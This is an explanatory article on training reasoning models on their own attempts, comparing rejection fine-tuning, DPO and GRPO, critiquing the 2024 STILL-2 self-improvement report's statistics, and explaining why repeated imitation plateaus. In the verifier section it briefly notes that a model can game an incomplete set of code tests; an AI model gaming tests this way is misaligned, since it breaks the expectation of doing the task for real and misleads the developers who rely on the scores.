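# Self-improvement in reasoning models: exploring hard problems, offline learning, and when repeated training stops helping

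## How a reasoning model is trained on its own attempts

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words long, before it gives a final answer. Like other language models, it produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on all the text so far. The same question will therefore usually produce different steps each time, and sometimes a different answer. Because some attempts succeed and others fail, developers can train the model further on its own attempts to make successful ones more likely. OpenAI's o1 and the openly released DeepSeek-R1 were the first models trained successfully this way, as Lambert (2025) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of language-model training. The rest of the industry soon followed.

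Researchers disagree about how far this kind of self-improvement can go. A 2024 report concluded that exploring hard problems keeps improving a reasoning model, while training on stored answers helps mainly in the first rounds. Judging that claim requires care because "exploring", "hard" and "improving" each have more than one meaning in the literature. The public evidence also comes mostly from open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), working on mathematics, code and synthetic puzzles.

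### Rollouts, verifiers and the loop

A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, including the reasoning and the answer. A verifier is a program or procedure that marks a rollout right or wrong, usually by comparing its final answer with a known one. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20. It puts its final answer in a marked box, a short script extracts it, and the rollout earns a reward of 1 if the answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier runs the model's program against a set of tests.

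Verifiers of this sort have limits. A correct answer can be written in several forms, so *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a matching tool that treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. The paper also leaves out proofs, which answer matching cannot easily check, and multiple-choice questions, where a model can pick an option without useful reasoning. For code, Bista (2026) warns in *Reinforcement Learning* that a model can game an incomplete set of tests. Answer matching also checks only the final answer, so a rollout that reaches 77 through two errors that cancel out earns the same reward as one with no errors.

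Training repeats a cycle called a round. The current model generates several rollouts for each problem in a batch, and the verifier marks them. A selection rule picks the rollouts, or pairs of rollouts, to train on. An update then adjusts the model's parameters to make text like the good rollouts more probable, and the adjusted model generates the rollouts for the next round. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning of this kind makes hundreds or thousands of passes over the data, compared with one or two for ordinary fine-tuning on written examples. People supply the problems and a way to check the answers, but they do not have to write out solutions because the model generates the reasoning.

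### Three update rules

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts the common training methods in a single form for comparison. Every method takes rollouts and raises or lowers the probability of each one. The methods differ in where the rollouts come from and in the size and direction of each change in probability.

Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) is the simplest. It throws away the wrong rollouts and trains the model to imitate the right ones, by maximising

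sum of log P(y | x) over all correct rollouts y,

where P(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the whole text y given problem x. Every correct rollout gets a push of 1 and every wrong one a push of 0. This is the same objective that developers use to train on human-written solutions, with the model's own text in their place. STaR and RAFT, two names that recur in the literature, are versions of it.

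Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs, each with a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r to the same problem. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(c)/R(c)) − log(P(r)/R(r)) ] ).

P is again the probability under the model in training, and R is the probability under a reference model, often a frozen copy of the starting point. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. At the start P and R are equal, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5. The bracket is now 10 and the loss has dropped to 0.31. The push on the model has also weakened to a little over half its initial strength, because it depends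 on how badly the model still separates the pair. Pairs that the model already separates well therefore have little effect on it. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less probable, provided the rejected one falls faster.

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, comes from the *DeepSeekMath* paper. It is a reinforcement learning algorithm, and it uses every rollout, including the failures. The model generates a group of rollouts on one problem, and each rollout gets a score, its advantage:

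A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

A positive advantage raises the rollout's probability and a negative one lowers it, in proportion to A. Older algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) train a second network to estimate how well an attempt should go, while GRPO uses the group average instead. A clipping term in the full objective limits how much one batch of rollouts can change the model, and the original version adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. In this basic form, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, so training reinforces a pointless detour in a correct solution as much as the step that solved the problem.

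### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two of them are correct. RFT adds the two correct rollouts to its training set and leaves out the other six. DPO trains on pairs of one correct and one wrong rollout. Twelve such pairs are possible here, and Lanchantin and colleagues pick one at random. For GRPO, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The scores sum to zero over the group.

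| Result of eight rollouts | RFT | DPO | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 6 wrong | imitates 2 | up to 12 pairs | +1.73 right, −0.58 wrong |
| 1 right, 7 wrong | imitates 1 | up to 7 pairs | +2.65 right, −0.38 wrong |
| 8 right | imitates 8 | no pair | 0 for all |
| 8 wrong | nothing to imitate | no pair | 0 for all |

GRPO gives a lone success a large weight, partly because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all rollouts agree. Some researchers regard the division as a bias and drop it, and Lanchantin and colleagues use the difference alone. Lambert points out that problems with a rare success among many failures then count for less, and those may be the ones most worth learning from. With the division, a single success in eight attempts weighs 2.65 times as much as a success on a problem the model solves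 half the time, compared with 1.75 times without it.

The last row of the table, where all eight rollouts fail, matters most for hard problems. RFT has no correct attempt to train on, and DPO has no answer to prefer. In GRPO, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (If the developer penalizes drift from a reference model, the penalty still affects the update, but it carries no information about the problem.) A verifier that gives partial credit, say for passing three tests out of ten, can partly fix this. With a right-or-wrong mark, all three methods use computing time on eight long attempts from which the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

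If a single rollout succeeds with probability p, eight independent rollouts all fail with probability (1 − p)^8. That is 10 percent when p is 25 percent, 66 percent when p is 5 percent, and 92 percent when p is 1 percent. A problem with a 1 percent success rate needs about 69 rollouts for an even chance of one success. Many developers remove such problems before training to avoid wasting rollouts on them. Lambert describes a common filter that samples perhaps 16 rollouts per problem and keeps only the problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80 percent of the time. This makes training efficient but excludes the hardest problems.

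When the model solves an easy problem on all eight attempts, GRPO and DPO have no failures to contrast with the successes, but RFT still trains the model to imitate all eight. RFT's training set therefore fills up with problems the model can already solve. Without a correction, a problem with a 95 percent success rate contributes 19 times as many examples as one with a 5 percent success rate.

### Which loss, how fresh the data, and what gets sampled

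The choice of loss (RFT, DPO or GRPO) is separate from the choice of how old the rollouts can be, though discussions of these methods often conflate the two. Lanchantin and colleagues express age as s, the number of parameter updates between refreshes of the generating model. In online training, s is 1, so every update uses rollouts from the latest model. Offline training generates all its rollouts from the starting model beforehand, so s is infinite. Anything in between is semi-online. For example, a run organised in rounds, with 500 updates on each fresh batch, has s = 500.

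Some losses work with either stored or freshly generated data. DPO can train on pairs the current model has just produced, though people usually think of it as an offline method because its inventors designed it for stored pairs. RFT also has an online version, which Shao and colleagues treat as a separate method. GRPO is less flexible because its derivation assumes rollouts from the current model or a very recent one, so Lanchantin and colleagues keep it strictly online. Comparing offline DPO with online GRPO therefore changes both the loss and the age of the data, and either could explain a difference in the results.

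Fresh rollouts matter because stored ones come from an earlier version of the model. Early in training, the old and current versions make much the same mistakes. As their mistakes diverge, stored rollouts become less useful, because making an error less likely achieves little if the model has already stopped making it. But using fresh data means that generation and training have to wait for each other, and a few very long rollouts can leave expensive hardware idle.

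Exploration means sampling in a way meant to find correct solutions that the model rarely or never produces by default. Examples include drawing far more rollouts on difficult problems, raising the temperature (a setting that makes improbable tokens more likely), and searching through a tree of partial solutions. Papers often use the word more loosely, for any rollout generated during training. Shao and colleagues call the output of online sampling "exploration results", yet they used an ordinary sampling method and left tree search to future work. An online run at default settings has completely fresh data but may still never find a solution that the starting model could not easily have found. Exploration can also happen offline, if someone uses a lot of computing time on hard problems once and stores the results.

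### What counts as improvement

The usual measure is pass@1, the chance that a single rollout is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Some papers instead take one answer per problem with the randomness switched off. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k rollouts is correct. For a problem with success rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so it can be close to 1 even when p is small, if k is large enough. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves problems, while pass@k for large k is closer to a measure of which problems it can solve at all.

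Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@64. For example, a model might solve one problem on a two-problem test 40 percent of the time and the other 4 percent of the time, giving a pass@1 of 22 percent and a pass@64 of about 96 percent. If training raises its success rate on the easier problem to 90 percent but lowers it to zero on the harder one, pass@1 roughly doubles to 45 percent and pass@64 falls to 50 percent.

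*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that, conversely, a small training step that raises pass@k must lower pass@1 under certain conditions. This can happen because pass@k gives more weight to harder problems. If p is the model's success rate on a problem, the slope of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 5, the slope is about 4 on a problem with a 5 percent success rate and 0.0005 on one with a 90 percent success rate. The harder problem therefore almost entirely determines the direction of training for pass@5, and the objective barely penalizes a change that makes the model worse at the easier one.

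*Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) sorts test problems into those the model solved by default before training, those it solved only when sampled K times, and those it did not solve at all. The change in default accuracy equals the gains on the second and third groups minus the losses on the first. Suppose the groups hold 60, 25 and 15 percent of the problems. If training fixes 40 percent of the second group and 5 percent of the third, and breaks 5 percent of the first, accuracy rises by 10 + 0.75 − 3 = 7.75 points. Nearly all of the gain comes from greater reliability on problems the model could already solve with repeated sampling. A gain of about the same size could also come mostly from the third group, which would mean the model had learned to solve problems that it had failed in all K samples before training.

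A hard problem is one that the starting model fails in all of a stated number of rollouts. That number should always be given when a problem is called hard, because a few failures are weak evidence that the model can't solve it. After eight failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 31 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After 128, the limit is about 2 percent. Usage varies, however. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) labels a problem hard if the starting model gets at most one of eight rollouts right, which includes problems that do give a learning signal.

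A plateau is a stretch of training in which further rounds or steps bring no gain larger than measurement error, on a stated metric and a stated set of problems. Measurement error is larger than it appears from many training curves. On a test of 300 problems, a model that solves 70 percent has a standard error of 2.6 points from the choice of problems alone, and variation between training runs with different random seeds adds more. Chaudhry counts a difference between two methods as real only if it exceeds twice the standard deviation across seeds and points the same way on a second, harder test. A similar threshold suits comparisons between successive rounds of training. Measuring a plateau accurately is not enough to identify its cause. GRPO stops learning once the rollouts in every group are all right or all wrong, which can happen when the model has mastered nine tenths of the problems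 or only half.

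## The 2024 claim and the experiment behind it

*Imitate, Explore, and Self-Improve* (Min, Chen and colleagues, 2024) claims that exploring hard problems keeps improving a reasoning model, while training on stored answers helps mainly at first. The report came from a group based mainly at Renmin University of China that wanted to reproduce OpenAI's o1, whose training methods were secret. A month before this report, the group had published a different attempt, in which a second model scored partial solutions and a tree search followed the promising ones. The scoring model worked poorly outside its own subject, the search was slow, and more training did not make the system better. In December 2024 the group replaced that system with STILL-2, a simpler one in which a single model writes its reasoning and answer in one pass.

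### How STILL-2 was built

Min and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They first trained it on long solutions by two stronger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview and QwQ-32B-preview, a method called distillation. They could not use o1 as a teacher because its users see only a summary of its reasoning. The problems came from mathematics competitions, the "Hard" category of the programming site LeetCode, science exams and riddles. The group deleted garbled and repetitive solutions, and also short ones, because longer examples had tended to give better results. One distilled set had 3,900 examples, and a smaller set of 1,100 was the seed for self-improvement.

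In the next stage, exploration, the current model worked on hard problems with known answers. It produced up to 20 rollouts per problem, stopping when one reached the right answer. The verifier compared only final answers. "Hard" refers to the problems' source, roughly at the level of a mathematical olympiad or the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rather than to how many times the model had failed them.

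The group then chose among the correct rollouts by length and perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text of T tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × sum of log P(token) over all T tokens ).

The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of one tenth. Min and colleagues dropped short or noisy rollouts and used high perplexity to pick out solutions that the current model was unlikely to produce. They expected the model to gain most from correct solutions of this kind.

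The group added the chosen rollouts to the distilled examples and trained on the combined set with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the general term for training a model to imitate example solutions. This is RFT with a teacher's solutions mixed in. Each round restarted from the original Qwen model. Continuing from the previous round's model brought no benefit, possibly because the training sets were so small. The group then had the newly trained model explore and added its correct rollouts to the set.

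A second branch applied DPO to the model from the first round of SFT. Each pair contrasted a correct rollout that had high perplexity with a wrong one that had low perplexity, to train the model to prefer correct solutions even when it found errors more likely. The group also tried applying DPO only to the reasoning, on the grounds that the written-up solution is nearly fixed once the reasoning is complete, and tried adding an ordinary imitation loss to stabilise training.

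### The scores

Min and colleagues tested the models on 500 competition problems from the MATH collection, the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and 198 multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA test. They used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The scores are percentages of problems solved.

| Training | MATH | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 80.0 | 13.3 | 43.4 |
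| 1,100 distilled | 86.0 | 33.3 | 48.0 |
| 1,100 distilled + 700 explored | 87.1 | 40.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,100 distilled + 1,600 explored | 87.4 | 46.7 | 53.0 |
| 1,100 distilled + 1,800 explored | 89.8 | 40.0 | 56.1 |
| 1,100 distilled, then DPO with 300 explored | 87.2 | 30.0 | 49.5 |
| 1,100 distilled, then DPO with 1,000 explored | 85.4 | 46.7 | 51.0 |
| 3,900 distilled | 90.2 | 46.7 | 55.1 |

Distillation alone accounts for much of the improvement. The first 1,100 examples raised the number of AIME problems solved from 4 to 10, and exploration added two to four more in the SFT runs. The group also lists gains relative to the starting model, so a score of 46.7 percent on AIME (14 problems, up from 4) appears as an increase of 251 percent.

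The runs with 1,600 and 1,800 explored examples have exactly the same scores as two runs in a separate experiment on the mixture of training data, so they are almost certainly the same runs. The first used only mathematics, and the second included other subjects. The last increase therefore changed the kind of data as well as the amount, which may be why GPQA rose while AIME fell by two problems.

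A third run in the mixture experiment left out the hard mathematics problems. The resulting model scored 86.0 percent on MATH, 33.3 on AIME and 51.0 on GPQA, no better than the seed model on the two mathematics tests. Min and colleagues take this as evidence that hard problems matter. However, the average solution in the training set was also shorter, at 2,866 compared with 3,162 in the full mixture. They also do not give the number of examples in each mixture. Hard problems may have mattered mainly because they call for long solutions, which is close to the group's own interpretation.

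The DPO runs are harder to read. Varying the two settings gave these scores:

| DPO applied to | Imitation loss added | MATH | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and solution | no | 86.2 | 33.3 | 52.5 |
| Reasoning and solution | yes | 87.2 | 26.7 | 43.9 |
| Reasoning only | no | 85.4 | 46.7 | 51.0 |
| Reasoning only | yes | 87.6 | 33.3 | 50.5 |

With the imitation loss, scores were lower on AIME and GPQA and higher on MATH. The stronger DPO result in the main table matches the third row, which has the best AIME score of the four and the worst MATH score. Min and colleagues call the focus on reasoning promising, but they note that their results fluctuated across runs and ask for more thorough experiments.

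### What the conclusion claims

The paper concludes that exploration and self-improvement can effectively strengthen slow, deliberate reasoning. It also concludes that the gains from offline methods "seem to occur primarily in the initial iterations", especially on difficult tasks. A summary can easily drop the word "seem", which makes the second finding tentative. The paper's conclusion also doesn't say how long exploration continues to help, so a summary saying that exploration "keeps improving" reasoning would be stronger than the original wording.

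In the discussion of results, however, Min and colleagues write that the gains from *iterative training*, meaning the whole cycle including exploration, were often limited to the first iterations, and that scores on some benchmarks might then fluctuate. They suspect that 20 rollouts were too few for the model to reach a correct answer on some of the challenging problems, which left it nothing to learn from them. They propose a longer search to address this.

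Elsewhere in their report, Min and colleagues say that hard problems with known answers are scarce and that the cycle exhausts the supply after a few iterations. This would call for new problems rather than more rollouts, which help only while some problems remain unsolved. Min and colleagues do not report how many problems remained unsolved after 20 attempts, though they say a reasonable number of rollouts was enough for most of the problems they collected. They also never varied the limit. The rollout explanation is plausible and fits the way RFT and DPO lose their signal when every rollout fails, but the experiment did not test it.

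### Two parts of one pipeline

The larger problem is that the experiment never compared exploration with offline learning. Every self-improved model in the table was trained with SFT or DPO on rollouts from exploration, so if the gains faded, the cause could be the search, the stored data, the loss or the supply of problems. Separating these would require at least one run with more exploration and the same training method, and another with the same problems and continuously refreshed rollouts.

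The second of these would have been online reinforcement learning, which the group postponed because it lacked the computing power. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports an online run by the same group in which accuracy was still rising. That run started from a different version of Qwen2.5-32B, so its scores can't show how online training would have changed STILL-2's results. STILL-2 was itself only loosely offline, because newly trained models kept adding rollouts.

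The rows of the main table also do not trace successive rounds. Exploration took so long that the group pooled every correct rollout from all its experimental models and drew the explored examples from that pool. The run with 1,600 examples did not necessarily follow the run with 700, and its examples could have come from models that were not its predecessors. The table therefore shows roughly what happens as the amount of explored data grows. Min and colleagues state their finding about "initial iterations" from experience, without the round-by-round scores from a single run that a reader would need to check it.

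The shared pool also makes the role of the 1,100 seed examples less clear. The report does not rule out that a model trained on the larger distilled set contributed rollouts, which would have brought some of the teachers' extra influence into the "explored" data.

### Thirty problems

AIME carries most of the argument about challenging tasks, and each of its 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. The standard error of a right-or-wrong score is √(p(1 − p)/n), as Miller sets out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). For a score of 40 percent, that is

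√(0.4 × 0.6 / 30) = 0.089,

or about 9 points. Even this is slightly optimistic. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual error bars are too narrow on small tests, and they recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For 12 correct answers out of 30, the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 25 to 58 percent. Every trained model in the two tables has an AIME score inside that range.

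Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this suggests, because all the models attempted the same 30 problems. Models tend to fail the same problems, so part of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from another. If two models had attempted separate sets of problems, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 12.6 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of model pairs and found that the paired error of a difference is usually close to the error of a single score, which is about 9 points here. A gain would then need to be about 17.5 points, or six whole problems, to meet the conventional 95 percent standard. The largest gain over the seed model is four problems, from 10 to 14.

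Even in the best case, the gain could be due to chance. Suppose the model with 1,600 explored examples solved every problem that the seed model solved, plus four others. If the two models were equally good, each of those four problems could have gone either way, and the probability that one model or the other would win all four is 2 × (1/2)^4, or 12.5 percent. The later fall from 46.7 to 40.0 percent is only two problems, too few to support a claim that progress had stopped. The best DPO run is also weak evidence. The four DPO settings average 35 percent on AIME, and with errors of this size, the best of four equally good models would typically score between 41 and 44 percent by luck alone.

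In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed. On small tests such as AIME 2024, the standard deviation between runs could reach 15 points. They recommend averaging scores over at least ten runs.

Greedy decoding does not solve this problem. It removes the deliberate randomness, but Miller points out that a question the model would otherwise answer correctly 55 percent of the time can become one it always gets right, and a 45 percent question one it always gets wrong. The final score then depends more heavily on which questions happen to be on the test. Greedy output is also not fully repeatable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured a standard deviation of up to 9 points on AIME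 2024 for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model when only the type and number of processors and the batch size changed. The two most probable tokens are often almost tied, so a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen and, as a result, the rest of a long solution.

Gains on AIME 2024 are hard to interpret for two further reasons. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of related self-training methods, notes that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory. Because all the STILL-2 runs began from the same Qwen model, memorised problems would probably inflate the scores overall more than the differences between them. The review also notes that even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models, an effect absent in the Llama and OLMo families. This affects the differences more directly, because a higher score after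 training on selected rollouts does not establish that the selection caused it.

### What holds up

The larger tests give better evidence, and their results count against the conclusion about early gains. The model trained with 1,800 explored examples solved 19 more of the 500 MATH problems and 16 more of the 198 GPQA problems than the seed model did. By Wang's rule of thumb, each gain is a little more than twice its standard error. The first 700 explored examples added only about one point on each test, and most of the improvement came with the later additions. So these tests show no flattening as explored data accumulates, although the subject mixture changed in the last step, which makes even that uncertain.

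Self-generated solutions also did about as well as additional solutions from a teacher. The run with 1,100 distilled and 1,800 explored examples scored within two problems of the run with 3,900 distilled examples on each of the three tests, behind on MATH and AIME and ahead on GPQA. This result is useful for a group with limited access to a stronger model, subject to the doubt about where the pooled rollouts came from. Leaving out the hard problems lowered the MATH score by 3.8 points compared with the full mixture, again more than twice the standard error, so the hard problems, or the long solutions that come with them, seem to have helped.

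The finding that a small, well-chosen set of examples can bring out long reasoning has held up best. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on 1,000 examples selected for difficulty, diversity and quality, and it reached 50 percent on AIME 2024 before they extended its thinking time. *LIMO* (2025) reports 57.1 percent on AIME after training on 817 examples. These results weaken the case that STILL-2 needed exploration to pass 33 percent on AIME, since better seed examples could apparently have done the same.

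The contrast drawn in 2024 between exploration and offline learning is best treated as a hypothesis. Testing it requires holding the model and the problems fixed while changing the number of rollouts, the age of the data and the training loss one at a time.

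## Why repeated imitation of correct answers runs out

Several groups have published the round-by-round scores that the STILL-2 report lacked for rejection fine-tuning (RFT), in which a model imitates its own correct rollouts. The method goes back to *STaR* (2022). Zelikman and colleagues had a model attempt problems with step-by-step reasoning, and when its answer was wrong, they gave it the correct one and asked for reasoning that led to it. They trained the model on both its unaided correct solutions and those it wrote after seeing the answer, then repeated the process. ReST-EM, a 2023 method from Singh and colleagues, samples several rollouts per problem and imitates all the correct ones.

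Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, ran up to four rounds of RFT on Google's small Gemma 2 models, using grade-school word problems from GSM8K. In each round they replaced the training set with 2,000 new correct solutions, at most one per problem, so that the gains could not come from a growing training set. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, reran STaR and ReST-EM for three rounds on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used GSM8K and MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved, with the Qwen rows averaged over the three models and two tests.

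| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, RFT | 41.9 | 52.5 | 56.0 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, RFT | 66.4 | 81.1 | 82.3 | 82.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5, STaR (one rollout per problem) | 62.5 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 64.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5, ReST-EM (ten rollouts per problem) | 62.5 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.7 | – |

In every row, the first round brought more than half of the total gain. STaR peaked in round two. ReST-EM improved in all three rounds, but the third added only 0.7 points. Costello and colleagues tested on 500 questions, for a standard error of about 2.2 points, so neither the third nor the fourth round brought a measurable gain on its own for the smaller Gemma model. Their test also accepted only answers in exactly the right format, so some of the first-round gain may reflect better formatting.

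These experiments, like the others described below, used the same problems in every round, so they only show that progress plateaus on a fixed set of problems. The cause of the slowdown determines whether more rollouts, a different weighting of the examples, or fresh problems would help.

### Problems that yield no correct rollout

Since RFT needs at least one correct rollout, its chance of learning anything from a problem is the pass@k for that problem, with k the number of rollouts. For two low success rates p, that gives:

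| Success rate per rollout (p) | 20 rollouts | 512 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 18 percent | 99 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 2 percent | 40 percent |

STILL-2's limit of 20 rollouts would miss about four in five problems of the first kind and nearly all of the second. Raising the limit would catch more of them, but each correct solution takes 1/p rollouts on average. When p is 0.1 percent, that is 1,000 rollouts, possibly long ones, of which 999 are discarded.

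Further rounds can reduce the number of rollouts needed for a success if training on other problems raises p, the chance that a single rollout succeeds. A rise from 0.1 to 1 percent makes at least one success in 20 rollouts about nine times as likely. If p stays at 0.1 percent, three rounds of 20 are equivalent to 60 rollouts from the same model, with only a 6 percent chance of at least one success. Zhong and colleagues compared one round of training on 30 rollouts per problem from the starting model with three ReST-EM rounds of ten. The single round gave an average score of 67.4 and the three rounds gave 69.7, so updating the model between batches added about two points for the same number of rollouts.

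Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, tested how much the missing solutions matter by training four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The first round used human-written solutions, and progress stopped after the third. With only one or two rollouts per problem, three of the models fell below their first-round scores. The researchers then supplied a human-written solution for every problem that had no correct rollout, and scores improved for every model and every number of rollouts. This is good evidence that the missing solutions were holding training back. But the human solutions also added outside knowledge, so the improvement overstates what the models could have achieved by finding the solutions themselves.

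Ding and colleagues also tried to fill the gaps by sampling again, up to 64 or 128 times, on the problems that a model got right less than half the time. Llama 2 7B solved 52.6 percent of its training problems with 8 rollouts, 77.1 percent with 64 and 80.7 percent with 128. Only about a sixth of the problems left unsolved at 64 were solved at 128. If the model's success rate on each of them had been 1 percent, it would have solved nearly half with another 64 rollouts, so the rate on most of them must have been well below that.

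The effect on test scores was smaller still. Llama 2's average on the three collections it had trained on rose from 21.5 to 23.7 with 64 rollouts and to 23.8 with 128. Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-Math 7B did slightly worse with 128 rollouts than with 64, even though they had solved more training problems.

One likely reason repeated imitation stops helping is that some correct answers come from bad reasoning. Suppose a model solves a problem properly once in 1,000 attempts and reaches the right answer through an error five times. Five sixths of the "correct" rollouts would then train it on faulty reasoning, and more sampling would not improve the ratio. Ding and colleagues list this as a limitation of checking only final answers. *STaR* reports a similar difficulty with yes-or-no questions, where guessing produces many poor explanations.

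More rollouts help with problems that the model solves perhaps once in a hundred attempts, but rarer successes take a very large number of rollouts to find. If no attempt succeeds, reweighting can't help, because there is no correct example to weight. New problems give the model something else to learn from and may indirectly raise its chance of solving the ones it failed, but they don't provide solutions to those problems. Other methods use hints or partial solutions to help the model reach a first correct answer.

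### Easy problems crowd out hard ones

A hard problem that yields one or two correct rollouts can still have very little influence on training. Ding and colleagues compared a model's solutions to the MATH problems with the original human-written ones. The model's set contained a smaller share of difficult problems, and its solutions were shorter and had lower perplexity. Taking more rollouts on every problem would not correct this, because ten times as many rollouts produce about ten times as many examples of both the easy and the hard problems.

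In *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a simple mathematical model to show how the imbalance grows. They represent reasoning as a path through a Markov chain, a network of states in which the probability of each step depends only on the current state. An easy path uses only common steps, and a hard path includes at least one rare step. Each path gives the right answer on only some problems of a given type, and the simulated reasoner cannot tell in advance which path a problem needs.

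In the simulation, the reasoner initially takes the easy path 5.5 times as often as one of the hard paths. The easy path also solves 5.5 times as many problems (73 percent compared with 13 percent), so it appears about 30 times as often among correct rollouts (5.5 × 5.5). If the reasoner copied this mixture exactly, the ratio among its correct rollouts in the next round would be about 166 to 1. That hard path becomes rarer even though the verifier accepts it whenever it is right.

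Bu and colleagues prove that in this setting RAFT, a version of RFT, eventually pushes the probability of every useful hard path towards zero. Their proof also covers GRPO without a penalty for drifting from the reference model, so the effect is not peculiar to imitation. They then analyse a remedy, which is to discard a sampled path once its probability passes a threshold. The simulation gave these percentages of rollouts on the target task:

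| Training | Useful easy path | Useful hard paths | Useless paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 8.1 | 70.3 |
| RAFT | 95.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Easy paths discarded | 49.6 | 17.4 | 33.0 |

In this simulation, discarding easy paths more than doubled the share of useful hard ones but left a third of the rollouts useless. Multiplying each path's frequency by how often it is correct gives a pass@1 of about 70 percent after RAFT and less than 40 percent with discarding. The simulated network has only four layers of two states each, and rare paths are correct less often by assumption. A real language model can often use a problem's wording to select a suitable approach, which would weaken the effect.

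Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, shifted the training data of a real model towards difficult problems. They ran three rounds because earlier work had found that performance saturates at about three. With ordinary RFT, the performance of Llama 3 8B soon stalled or declined. The modified loop added a second model, the critic, which read each wrong rollout, pointed out the first faulty step and explained the error. The reasoning model then tried again, and any correct revisions joined the training set. Since only wrong rollouts went to the critic, most of the additional attempts were on problems the model found difficult.

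The modified loop reached 75.5 percent on GSM8K and 31.3 on MATH, compared with 64.6 and 20.2 for the ordinary one. Most of the advantage on the test came from the harder problems. Without extra computing time for difficult problems, the scores dropped to 70.1 and 27.9, so this allocation accounted for about half of the gain on GSM8K and a third on MATH. Much of the rest probably came from GPT-4o, a much stronger model that wrote the roughly 76,000 critiques of solutions used to train the critic. The experiment shows that a better supply of solutions to hard problems can delay saturation, but not that reweighting a model's own solutions would add 11 points.

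Costello and colleagues kept at most one solution per problem, so easy problems couldn't crowd out hard ones by contributing many examples each. Their scores still levelled off by the third round. Repeated easy examples therefore can't be the whole cause, although problems with no correct rollout were still missing from their data.

Reweighting can keep easy problems from crowding out harder ones that the model has solved at least once. A developer can limit the number of examples per problem, drop problems the model always solves, or direct more rollouts to problems it usually fails. New problems also help if the model solves them only some of the time. A new batch with the same mix of difficulty as the old one would soon reproduce the imbalance.

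### The model's solutions become less varied

RFT can also make a model lose valid ways of solving a problem that it already solves reliably. Suppose 1 percent of its rollouts use an unusual but valid method. A sample of ten rollouts will miss that method about 90 percent of the time. Training on such a sample, even if every answer in it is correct, makes the common methods more likely and the unusual one less likely to appear in the next round.

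Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, followed three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters through five rounds of training, the first on human-written solutions. They tested the models on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. Pass@1 generally rose, then flattened or dipped slightly after four or five rounds. They also sampled 50 rollouts per problem from one of the models, Mistral 7B, and measured how much the rollouts differed in wording, meaning and equations. Variety fell on all three measures, among both correct and incorrect rollouts. As RFT on GSM8K continued, the model also became worse at algebra problems from MATH, which it had not trained on.

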